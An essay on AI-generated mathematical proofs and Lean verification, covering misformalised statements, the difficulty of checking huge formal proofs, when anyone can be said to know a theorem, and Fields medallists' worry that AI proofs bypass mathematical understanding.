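Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. A person still has to make sure that the statement is the intended one. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

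$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so this is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. Lean would accept it as a statement but would not accept any proof of it.

The release included code for 290 theorems, but for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main result. In one paper the model offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Xena saw no reason to expect the remaining code to fail, but as of mid-November nobody had checked it systematically.

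Running the checker can be a problem too. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and wouldn't vouch for it until the company lent a machine with 96 cores. Most readers can't run such a check, so even with a formally checked proof, they usually rely on someone's testimony that the code compiled.

### When someone came to know

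If a manuscript is correct and its Lean code states the right theorem, then on the output view the model could know the theorem once it had written the proof. On the storage view it still didn't know the theorem, because writing the proof didn't change its parameters. Popper would count the text as objective knowledge as soon as it was written, but he would also have to count the three faulty manuscripts.

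Lean doesn't become a knower by accepting the proof, but its acceptance puts people in a position to know. Someone who has seen the code compile, and has checked that the formal statement matches the theorem, can know that the theorem is true without following the proof. If they skip the second check, they may know only that some formal statement is true. In the case of Lech's conjecture, they could know the corollary from the code, but to know the conjecture itself they would have to read the paper or trust someone who had.

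The second check can take a lot of work. In October the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof itself, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

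When a manuscript comes with no code, the first person to know whether its proof is correct may be the first mathematician to read it carefully. Until then, readers have only OpenAI's cautious assurance to go on.

Many mathematicians want more than to know that a theorem is true. In September, before this release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The declaration accepts that AI can solve major problems, but calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. New ideas used to spread through years of talks and simplifications until students could learn them from a textbook, and the signatories fear that many hurried solutions will cut this process short.

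In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind calls understanding partly a luxury. He argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they don't fully understand, and that no one person can understand the whole human proof of the classification. In the other reply, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding why a theorem is true differs from knowing that it is, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing results.

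The medallists and the two replies disagree about how much a truth is worth when nobody understands it. Neither reply disputes the medallists' goal, and the medallists don't deny that the theorems are true. A mathematician who trusts the Lean code can use a theorem in her next proof, but she would probably have to understand why it holds to see which of its assumptions she could drop.
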